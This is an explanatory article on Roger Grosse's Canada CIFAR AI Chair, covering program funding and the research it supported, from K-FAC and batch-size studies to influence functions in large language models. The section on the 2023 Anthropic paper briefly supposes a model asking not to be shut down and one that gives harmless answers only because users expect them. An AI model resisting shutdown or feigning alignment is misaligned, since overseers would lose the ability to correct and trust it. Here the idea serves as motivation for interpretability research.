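# Roger Grosse's Canada CIFAR AI Chair and the research done under it

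## What the chair pays for and how Grosse has held it

Roger Grosse is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who studies how the numbers inside neural networks change as the networks learn from data, and why those numbers settle where they do. His university page also lists a post on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, where he works on finding which training examples produced a given behavior. Since 2017 he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chair is a renewable five-year award of federal research money rather than a professorship, and its holder receives it on top of an ordinary university post.

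### Who pays, who chooses and what the money may buy

The chairs began with the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the first national AI strategy in any country, which Canada announced in its 2017 budget. The federal government funds them through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). They are run by CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit founded in 1982 that had an AI research program by 1983. In an evaluation of its funding to CIFAR, ISED (2022) put the first phase of the strategy at $125 million (Canadian dollars, here and below), with $86.5 million (69%) intended for the chairs. Each holder works at a university and belongs to one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Grosse is a founding member of Vector.

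Under the rules in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a program page from 2018, only the institutes could nominate professors for a chair, so professors did not apply as they would for a grant. A university that had a candidate had to ask CIFAR which institute to approach, and the candidate's strengths had to match that institute's research priorities. Nominees had to be leaders in their field or, if early in their careers, to have shown the potential to become leaders. These criteria all concern the person and do not include a project plan or budget. CIFAR then approved the nominations.

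The award lasts five years and, as Brooks wrote in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2025), is meant for pursuing research ideas and training students. The funding agreements between CIFAR and the institutes allow four kinds of spending: graduate students, a salary supplement for the chairholder, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED examined one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to salary and training for graduate students and 40% to the supplement for chairholders. ISED took this as confirmation that much of the money supports students. The similar share spent on professors' pay is to be expected in a program that competes with foreign employers for the same people.

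Chair holders tend to praise the freedom the money gives them. Liam Paull, a roboticist at the Université de Montréal, told Brooks (2025), in *Advancing AI research in Canada*, that the funds are "unrestricted". Given the four categories, he presumably meant that holders can choose what to research. David Rolnick of McGill University said the money had supported students working in high-risk areas that are harder to fund.

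CIFAR's directory profile, *Roger Grosse*, does not give the amount Grosse receives. The closest available figure is an average from Davidson (2026), *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, which listed 42 new and renewed chairs. That is about $571,000 per chair, or $114,000 a year over five years. The average is only a loose guide to Grosse's funding because he was not in the group, and 32 of the 42 chairs belonged to Amii and only five to Vector.

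CIFAR's public page about the program gives no rules on reporting or on leave in industry. Chairholders clearly report something, since ISED counted 2,397 peer-reviewed publications, 118 international policy consultations and 465 media interviews by them over the program's first four years. These totals cover all chairholders and don't show which work a particular chair paid for.

### From appointment to renewal

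CIFAR dates Grosse's appointment to 2017 and its renewal to 2023. The Institute for Advanced Study's page on his past stay there, *Roger Grosse*, dates the appointment to 2018. Both dates may be right. CIFAR announced its first 29 chairs in 2018, so a 2017 appointment might not have become public until then, and the renewal came five years after that announcement. The discrepancy matters only for work Grosse published in 2017 or very early in 2018. He had joined the Toronto faculty in 2016, so the chair kept someone who was already in Canada. This was common, as ISED classed 50 of the 105 chairs active in March 2021 as retention and 55 as recruitment.

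A normal term that began in 2023 would end in 2028. In May 2026, Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, reported that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027, citing Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR. That date was a minimum for all 143 holders, presumably set by the awards closest to expiry, so it does not imply that Grosse's funding ends then. The next round of renewals was in doubt that spring. CIFAR had just committed the last of the $162.2 million that the government gave it for 2021 to 2031. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another $186 million to carry the program to 2036, but the government had not agreed.

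The answer came in June 2026 with a new national strategy called AI for All. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits the government to increasing the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers". University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives the starting point as 143, which matches CIFAR's count from the month before. The figure of 130 is probably out of date, since ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists 129 chairs for 2023–24. Starting from 143, the planned increase is under 60 chairs rather than nearly 70.

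The sentence in the strategy that makes this commitment gives no dollar amount. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put the commitments to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute at over $200 million, but that is not a budget for chairs. Appointments have continued. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reported six new chairs under AI for All, two of them at McGill, and UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) announced West's appointment in October. Since the program is still adding people, it seems likely to have money for renewals in 2028, when Grosse's next one would be due.

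### A chair in Toronto and a job at Anthropic

CIFAR's profile lists Grosse at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. One version of the Vector Institute's page on Grosse is labelled "On leave". Another version lacks the label and lists a paper from 2024. Neither version is dated. They show that Grosse was on leave at some point, but not when the leave began or ended, or whether it changed what the chair paid for.

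Company ties are common among chairholders. CIFAR's directory lists Sanja Fidler with NVIDIA, Joelle Pineau with Cohere, Dzmitry Bahdanau with ServiceNow, Colin Raffel with Hugging Face and several others with DeepMind. A listing doesn't prove a current job. Michael Bowling is still listed with DeepMind, although Hemmadi notes that the company has closed the Edmonton office he helped lead. Grosse's own page confirms his company tie.

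One argument against such a tie is that it defeats the program's purpose, which is to recruit leading researchers to Canada and keep them there. On this view, a professor who gives working time to a foreign company has, to that extent, been recruited away, while the public keeps paying part of the bill. The premises appear in the government's own strategy, where ISED writes of "constant recruitment pressure from abroad" and complains that others capture and scale too much Canadian innovation. But that complaint is about the path from research to business, and applying it to chairholders is a further step.

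Some figures make the worry reasonable. *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* (Galang, 2019) cites a report by the Montreal firm Element AI in which 45% of the researchers it followed left Canada after their doctorates, against 33% who came in. A Paulson Institute ranking quoted in ISED's 2025 evaluation is more telling. Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second only to the United States, but 3% in 2022, which put it sixth. Its share fell even though the number of chairs grew over those years, which ISED attributes to other countries expanding faster. Neither the report's figures nor the ranking isolates people with joint posts. The most vivid case is Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, another Vector member. In the same month that CIFAR renewed his chair, Hemmadi reported that he had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence,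 a startup valued at US$4 billion that is trying to build self-improving AI.

Defenders can reply that the program was designed to allow work with industry. CIFAR's 2018 page lists the freedom to "interact with industry" among the purposes of a chair, along with research and training students. The people ISED interviewed for the 2022 evaluation named joint positions with industry among the reasons researchers came to Canada or stayed. Papers with authors from both the institutes and business rose from 16 in 2017–18 to 276 in 2020–21. On this view, a professor who couldn't work part-time for a company would realistically leave the university to work for one full-time, probably in California. Strome told Hemmadi that some top researchers still choose Canadian university posts over Silicon Valley money, for the quality of life and the network of colleagues.

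The survey evidence gives the defenders some support, but it isn't conclusive. In the 2025 evaluation, 61% of the chairholders who responded had considered a post abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. But considering a job abroad doesn't mean they would have taken one. The respondents were also receiving the money, and ISED had warned in 2022 that many of its interviewees were beneficiaries whose answers might be favorable for that reason.

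The defense is strongest when the company has a laboratory in Canada, because the joint post then keeps the researcher in the country. It is weaker when the company is based elsewhere, and then depends mostly on what the professor still does at the university. Whether Grosse would have given up his Toronto post without the chair cannot be inferred from survey percentages. He has at least continued to do research at Toronto. Anthropic's 2023 paper applying influence functions to large language models lists the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute as the affiliation of its three lead authors, including Grosse.

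### Connecting a paper to a chair

Papers from a government-funded project usually carry a grant number, but a chair supports a person for five years, and its money contributes to many papers at once by paying for things like a student's stipend, a computer or part of the professor's salary. The work nearly always has other funding too. In ISED's 2022 survey, 43 of 51 respondents from the AI strategy (84%) also had grants from Canada's three federal research councils.

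The most direct evidence of what a chair pays for comes from Gauthier Gidel, a chair holder at the Université de Montréal. He told Brooks that his chair had paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Quentin Bertrand, and named the line of theory that the two had developed together. CIFAR's profile of Grosse does not name any student or postdoc as paid for by his chair.

It does have a list headed "Relevant Publications", but inclusion there cannot mean that the chair paid for the work, because two of the five papers date from 2015 and 2009, before the chairs existed. The other three are from 2022 and include "If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?", a study of what a standard method for estimating the effect of single training examples computes.

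Acknowledgments are better evidence. The 2022 paper on influence functions credits the Government of Canada through CIFAR. The 2023 paper on the same subject names no public funder in its acknowledgments and lists Toronto and Vector only as affiliations.

Even the 2022 paper's acknowledgment is ambiguous, because CIFAR passes federal money to the institutes for more than chairs. According to ISED, 93% of the strategy's funding in the first phase went directly to the institutes, while 69% of the budget was for the chairs. Some of the money Vector received through CIFAR was therefore for other purposes, and a general acknowledgment may refer to the institute's resources, such as its computers. The 2022 paper has a documented link to the federal AI strategy and probably a link to the chair. The only documented link for the 2023 paper is that a chairholder led it.

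Grosse has had other support throughout. CIFAR lists a Connaught New Researcher Award (2017), an Ontario Early Researcher Award (2018), a Sloan Research Fellowship (2021) and a senior fellowship from Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program (2024). The Institute for Advanced Study also lists a Canada Research Chair in Probabilistic Inference and Deep Learning from 2017, which belongs to a separate federal program, and says the Charles Simonyi Endowment funded his stay at the Institute. Grosse also holds the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society at Toronto.

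### Four terms from the mathematics of training

A neural network's parameters, written together as a list θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input. The loss, L(θ), measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data, and training means changing θ to reduce the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. The slopes change as the parameters change, and the Hessian, H, describes this curvature with a square table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes with each parameter. For a small change δ in the parameters, the gradient and the Hessian together give the approximation L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ)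 + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. A network with a million parameters has a million entries in its gradient but a trillion in its Hessian. That is far too large to invert directly, and much of Grosse's research depends on finding approximations to the Hessian that take less computation.

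## Optimization, training dynamics and what influence functions measure, 2017 to 2022

Much of this research rests on K-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian that Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), two years before Grosse's appointment to the chair. They designed it to speed up training. It later proved useful for estimating how much a single training example contributed to a network's behavior, because both tasks require the inverse of the same very large matrix.

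### K-FAC

Gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction. A rate small enough to avoid overshooting where the loss curves steeply makes almost no progress where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian shortens the step in steep directions and lengthens it in flat ones. In a neural network, however, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss curves downward, and the corrected step would go uphill in those directions.

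The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, JᵀH_yJ, where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It comes from treating the outputs as linear in the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the common losses are.

K-FAC approximates this matrix one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its weights by a list of activations, a, from the layer below. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to this product. The derivative for the weight that connects input j to output i is a_j g_i. The curvature entry for that weight and the one that connects input l to output k is the average of a_j a_l g_i g_k over the data. K-FAC replaces this average with the average of a_j a_l times the average of g_i g_k. The block for the layer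 becomes A ⊗ S, where A is the covariance of the activations and S the covariance of the gradients (both taken without subtracting the mean). The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

Because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, it is enough to invert the two small matrices A and S. If V is the layer's gradient, arranged in the same shape as its weights, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, A and S together have two million entries, while the exact curvature block has a trillion. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inversion takes about two billion operations instead of about 10¹⁸.

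K-FAC assumes that products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. Martens and Grosse conceded that this probably never holds exactly under realistic conditions, though on a small digit classifier the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix. The simplest version of K-FAC also ignores curvature between layers. With these simplifications, and with inverses recomputed only every 20 steps, a K-FAC step took at most several times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a 2025 tutorial, still calls the method "arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning".

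### When larger batches stop helping

Each training step usually estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. Parallel hardware can process a large batch in about the time of a small one, so larger batches save time if they reduce the number of steps. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied how far increasing the batch size reduces the number of steps with different optimizers. Zhang did the work in a Google program for student researchers, and Grosse was the last of eight authors.

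They used a noisy quadratic model, a bowl-shaped loss in which each coordinate θᵢ has its own curvature hᵢ and gradient noise of variance cᵢ. With learning rate η and batch size B, one step is

θᵢ(t+1) = (1 − ηhᵢ)θᵢ(t) + η√(cᵢ/B) εᵢ,

where εᵢ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term pulls the coordinate toward its minimum at zero, and the second knocks it away again. The two balance when the variance reaches ηcᵢ/(Bhᵢ(2 − ηhᵢ)). With curvature 1, noise 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 0.053 at batch size 1 and 0.0053 at batch size 10.

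With small batches, reaching a given loss requires a low learning rate to limit the effect of noise, which makes progress slow. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the noise, which allows twice the learning rate and so half as many steps. But a learning rate above 2/h makes a coordinate with curvature h overshoot by more than it corrects, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Near that limit, larger batches no longer speed up training, because the flattest directions, rather than noise, limit progress. The batch size at which this happens is the critical batch size.

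Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. At low learning rates, this has about the same effect as raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − β). It increases noise as well as speed, so with small batches it is no better than using a higher learning rate. With large batches, speed is limited by the highest learning rate at which training remains stable, and momentum helps training go faster despite that limit.

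Preconditioning, as in K-FAC, rescales the gradient using an estimate of the curvature, which narrows the gap between steep and flat directions. Zhang and colleagues gave their model curvatures from 1 down to 1/10,000. At a learning rate of 1, each step shrinks the flattest coordinate by only 0.01%. Dividing each gradient by the square root of its curvature raises this to 1%, but it also amplifies the noise in flat directions, so the benefit is clearest with large batches.

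The predictions matched results on real networks well. The experiments covered five architectures on three image datasets and one language dataset, with separate tuning for each combination of optimizer and batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case. Momentum made no difference at small batch sizes but extended the range of useful batch sizes upward. K-FAC and Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter separately, sometimes needed fewer steps even with the smallest batches.

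These results are measured in steps, and a K-FAC step takes longer, so they don't show which optimizer finishes first. The model also assumes fresh data at every step, so it leaves out overfitting. This omission may matter, because on one of the larger networks the differences between optimizers shrank considerably when the target was accuracy on the training data instead of on held-out data.

### Proximal steps and warm starts

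Two of the 2022 papers on CIFAR's list use ideas that reappear in the work on influence functions. In *Amortized Proximal Optimization*, Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022) started from an idealized training step that balances lowering the loss on the current batch against separate penalties for changing the network's other predictions and for moving its weights. Solving this optimization problem at every step would take too much computation, so their method learns an update rule that does well on it and adjusts the rule every ten steps.

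The learned rule usually matched K-FAC without inverting any matrices, which made it more robust to rounding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs named after the institute, K-FAC's accuracy with one standard network fell from 94.6% to 92.7% when the arithmetic was reduced to 16 bits, while the learned rule's stayed at about 94.8%. K-FAC still did better on one hard image-reconstruction task.

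Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, studied problems with one optimization nested inside another. In one test, the outer problem was to design a single synthetic image that could replace 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, and the inner problem was to train a classifier on it. Restarting the classifier from scratch after each change to the image gave 30.7% accuracy on the real digits, while continuing from the previous weights, a warm start, gave 90.8%. But a new classifier trained on the final image reached only 12.9%, close to chance. The warm-started weights had accumulated information from every earlier version of the image, so the final image explained almost none of their accuracy. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) describes this as overfitting and information leakage, and notes that the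 accompanying proofs concern quadratic problems.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017. Retraining the model with the change would measure this effect directly, but it would require a full training run for each example.

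Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on one example z, and let L(θ) be the average over all N training examples, with its minimum at θ*. Giving z extra weight ε moves the minimum to a new point θ(ε), where the gradient of the combined loss is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives H·dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The gradient describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Adding a copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing it to ε = −1/N. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of another loss, such as the loss on a test example, estimates the effect on that loss. The product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient takes a lot of computation but is computed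 only once, after which each training example requires one gradient and one multiplication.

As a simple example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, which is also the θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)². The Hessian of this loss is 1. If 8 is added, its gradient at θ = 3 is −5, so the influence function formula predicts that θ will shift by 5/4 = 1.25. The mean of the five numbers is 4, so the actual shift is 1. The formula overshoots because it leaves out the curvature that the new value adds. With 4,000 numbers instead of four, the error would be negligible.

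A neural network's Hessian is often impossible to invert, so practitioners use the Gauss-Newton Hessian and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. In the example, setting λ to 1 doubles the curvature and halves the prediction to 0.625, which is now too low.

### The retraining objection

The derivation assumes a convex loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters by removing training examples, retraining, and comparing the real changes in test loss with the predicted ones. They mainly used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

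On a tiny network for classifying flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. On CIFAR-10, however, some fairly deep networks still reached about 0.7 without weight decay.

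Basu and colleagues pointed out a problem that makes their ImageNet result weaker evidence than it looks. When they trained the model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image from 1.2 million could easily change the loss by less than that, so the retrained model was an unreliable standard of comparison.

### Five sources of mismatch

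Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took up this problem in the paper that credits federal money through CIFAR. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Retraining begins from the original random parameters, while the formula describes changes near the trained ones. A large network has many equally good minima, and the two starting points lead to different ones.
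2. The proximity gap. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap. Most training stops before the minimum, so further training changes the model whether or not an example is missing.
4. The linearization error, which comes from replacing a curve with its slope, as in the prediction of 1.25 instead of 1.
5. The solver error, from computing the inverse only approximately. A common shortcut, cutting off an infinite series early, adds hidden damping, as Vicol and colleagues had shown.

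They measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data, deleting 20 different examples in turn. A selection of the results:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
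| AlexNet, digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Together, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all of the mismatch, though AlexNet's proximity gap alone is smaller than its solver error. The transformer, the only language model in the study, has by far the largest linearization and solver errors.

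Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula approximates something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ is the trained model, whether or not it has converged, the PBRF for extra weight ε on example z is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one. For squared error, it is half the squared distance. The first term penalizes changes to the model's current predictions, the second applies the change in the example's weight, and the third penalizes changes to the parameters. The two penalties closely resemble those in amortized proximal optimization. When ε is zero, the trained model is already the solution, so any movement comes from reweighting the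 example and not from extra training.

For the average of four numbers with damping of 1, the PBRF gives a shift of 0.556. The damped formula gives 0.625, which is 37.5% below the true shift of 1 but only 12.5% above the PBRF's shift.

The contrast was stronger for the networks. Across five architectures trained on digits, the Pearson correlation (which compares values instead of ranks) between influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. It ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 for warm-start retraining and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Rankings agreed with the PBRF less consistently, with Spearman correlations from 0.52 to 0.99.

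### Whether the reply rescues the method

Bae and colleagues wrote that influence functions "can be seen as giving accurate answers to a different question". A worry is that they defined that question, the PBRF, to match what influence functions already compute. The PBRF's definition includes the formula's damping and starting point and, like the formula, excludes the effect of further training. A high correlation between the two therefore shows that the linearization and the solver work well, but does not show whether the PBRF is worth knowing.

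Some of the evidence avoids this circularity because it comes from retraining and doesn't involve the PBRF. In one experiment they continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of training for longer. The Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05 to 0.69 on clothing images and from 0.44 to 0.92 on data on buildings' energy use. So part of what Basu and colleagues counted as failure was probably a fault in the standard of comparison, as their own ImageNet check suggests.

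Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training digits, then inspected examples in order of each example's estimated effect on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% by PBRF score uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. Inspecting 20% at random would find about 20% of them. This is useful for cleaning data, though the test was small and random inspection is an easy baseline to beat.

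The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss because asking whether a model would have behaved differently had it never seen a document is a question about training from the beginning, and the estimates were close to useless for that question in these experiments. Researchers disagree about the size of the gap. Basu and colleagues had compared retraining from scratch with retraining from the trained parameters and found similar results. Strong weight decay and long training can shrink the gap, which may explain why the results differed, but the two groups also disagreed about whether depth matters. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and still described the cause of the fragility as unclear.

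This answer gives influence functions a defensible meaning as a way to find the training examples that most affect a model as it stands, but not as a way to tell what the model would have been like without an example. It also provides a standard for testing better algorithms. Better algorithms were needed because the solver in these experiments ran 5,000 to 10,000 steps, repeated five times, for each inverse-Hessian product, on networks that were tiny compared with a commercial language model. K-FAC's factors can be inverted once and reused for every query, and Anthropic's 2023 paper used a refined version, EK-FAC.

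## The 2023 paper on influence functions in large language models

Until August 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion.

Grosse and his colleagues wanted to know what kind of process produces a model's answers. A language model that asks not to be shut down could be piecing together sentences from its training data, imitating a type of character found there, or working out that it can't reach its goals once someone turns it off. Each process could produce the same words, so the output alone doesn't show which one was at work. The difference matters for safety because a copied phrase is a much smaller problem than a plan. In an extreme case, which the researchers thought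 very unlikely but hard to rule out, a model would give harmless answers only because it knew that users expected them.

In *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic called influence functions a top-down approach. They start from a model's behavior, while mechanistic interpretability works up from single neurons and small circuits. The most influential training text should be nearly identical to the output if the model is splicing passages together, but if the two share only a theme, the model has probably learned something more abstract.

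The four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were research models, separate from Claude. Many of the answers studied came from an Anthropic chat assistant built on a larger model than any of the four.

### From a query to a score

A query is a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". The quantity to explain is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt, θ). The calculation has three steps:

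1. Fit EK-FAC to the model's Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, once per model.
2. For each query, compute the gradient of f and precondition it with the damped curvature: q = (G + λI)⁻¹∇f(θ).
3. For each candidate training sequence z, compute the gradient of its loss and take the dot product with q, with the sign reversed: influence = −q·∇ℓ(z, θ).

A positive score means that extra weight on the sequence would make the completion more likely.

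Preconditioning can change which training sequence ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameters, with damped curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the query gradient is (2, 1). The first training sequence has the gradient (−1, −1) and the second has (−3, 0). Without preconditioning, they score 3 and 6. Dividing the query gradient by the curvatures gives (0.5, 2), and the scores become 2.5 and 1.5. The second sequence has the larger gradient, but that gradient lies in a direction where the loss curves steeply, so the parameters hardly move.

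### What EK-FAC corrects

K-FAC's matrix for a layer is A ⊗ S. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of the layer's weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of those directions. K-FAC constrains every eigenvalue to be the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers determine a million curvatures.

EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared gradient in that direction. For example, if a single weight's activation and gradient both equal 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, the average square of each is 2, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to get a curvature of 4. EK-FAC instead averages the square of their product, which gives 8. Without damping, K-FAC's underestimate would make the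 estimated parameter change twice as large as it should be.

The correction matters more in transformers, the type of network behind these language models, because they apply the same weights to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. With the 512-token sequences used here, a layer's gradient is a sum of 512 terms. The curvature is 512 times that of a single token if the terms are unrelated, and 512² times if they are identical. Real directions presumably lie in between, with grammatical roles closer to the first case and the topic of a text closer to the second. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full sums. This corrects the curvature along each direction, though the directions may still be somewhat wrong.

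Damping only requires adding λ to every eigenvalue, and the researchers set λ to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. EK-FAC's main drawback is its memory use, since a layer with as many inputs as outputs requires storing three numbers per weight. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they split A and S into two blocks each and ignored correlations between the blocks. In a test on the smallest model, this kind of splitting slightly lowered agreement with full EK-FAC.

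### Searching the training data

Once the inverse Hessian was handled, the bottleneck was computing the training gradients. Doing this for every sequence in the training data would take as much computation as training the model, which cost millions of dollars, and a simple search would repeat it for each query.

One remedy was to filter the data first with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. Only the 10,000 best matches for each query went on to the gradient calculation. But the filter removes the most interesting sequences, those related to the query in meaning but not in wording. It also makes queries hard to compare, because differences between their results may come only from the filter.

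The alternative, query batching, works because a training gradient doesn't depend on the query. Each training gradient can be computed once and compared with many preconditioned query gradients, if these fit in memory. A full gradient is about as large as the model, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each of its matrices to rank 32. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 then takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression barely changed the scores and allowed them to process hundreds of queries together. They estimated that an unfiltered search of about 5 million sequences would usually find as many highly influential ones as TF-IDF did, and they searched at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens.

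### Checking the estimates

The researchers could not feasibly retrain a large language model without one sequence, so they used the PBRF, the response of a model that stays close to its current outputs and parameters, as the standard of comparison. The small tests used two regression datasets and three image datasets, with 500 random training examples and ten different test examples for each. The larger test used five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, for which the researchers could only approximate the PBRF with a long run of optimization.

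EK-FAC was compared with LiSSA, the usual iterative solver, which has to start again for each query, and with the plain dot product between gradients, which ignores curvature. On every task, both EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took at most a tenth of the computing time over several queries, including the time to fit it.

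EK-FAC and the plain dot product also retrieve different text. Grosse and colleagues used both methods to rank 100,000 sequences for the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". Of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, 36 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50.

These tests support EK-FAC as a fast substitute for LiSSA. They don't address the older question of whether the PBRF is the right thing to estimate, which the researchers explicitly left open. Also, the largest model in the direct comparison had 810 million parameters, while the most striking findings come from the model with 52 billion.

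### Many small influences

A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A completion of several sentences contains far more information than a score of 1 represents, so they concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples.

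The influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which the number of sequences above a threshold shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries.

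Diffuse influence could also mean that the method fails to detect copying. To check, the researchers used six famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The top results for each contained the exact passage. Apart from famous quotations, they found no comparable source for the assistant's ordinary answers. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, though they could have missed subtler kinds of memorization.

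### More abstract matches in larger models

The influential text changed with the size of the model. These are examples that Grosse and colleagues chose to display, with scores in brackets:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Why an AI shouldn't trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom", as the answer does (0.681) | An article on designing safe goals for a cleaning robot (0.126) |
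| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator (0.411) | An explanation of averages using four girls' friendships (0.081) |
| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
| How economists measure inflation | A textbook passage on the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Exam notes that mention the same index (0.055) |

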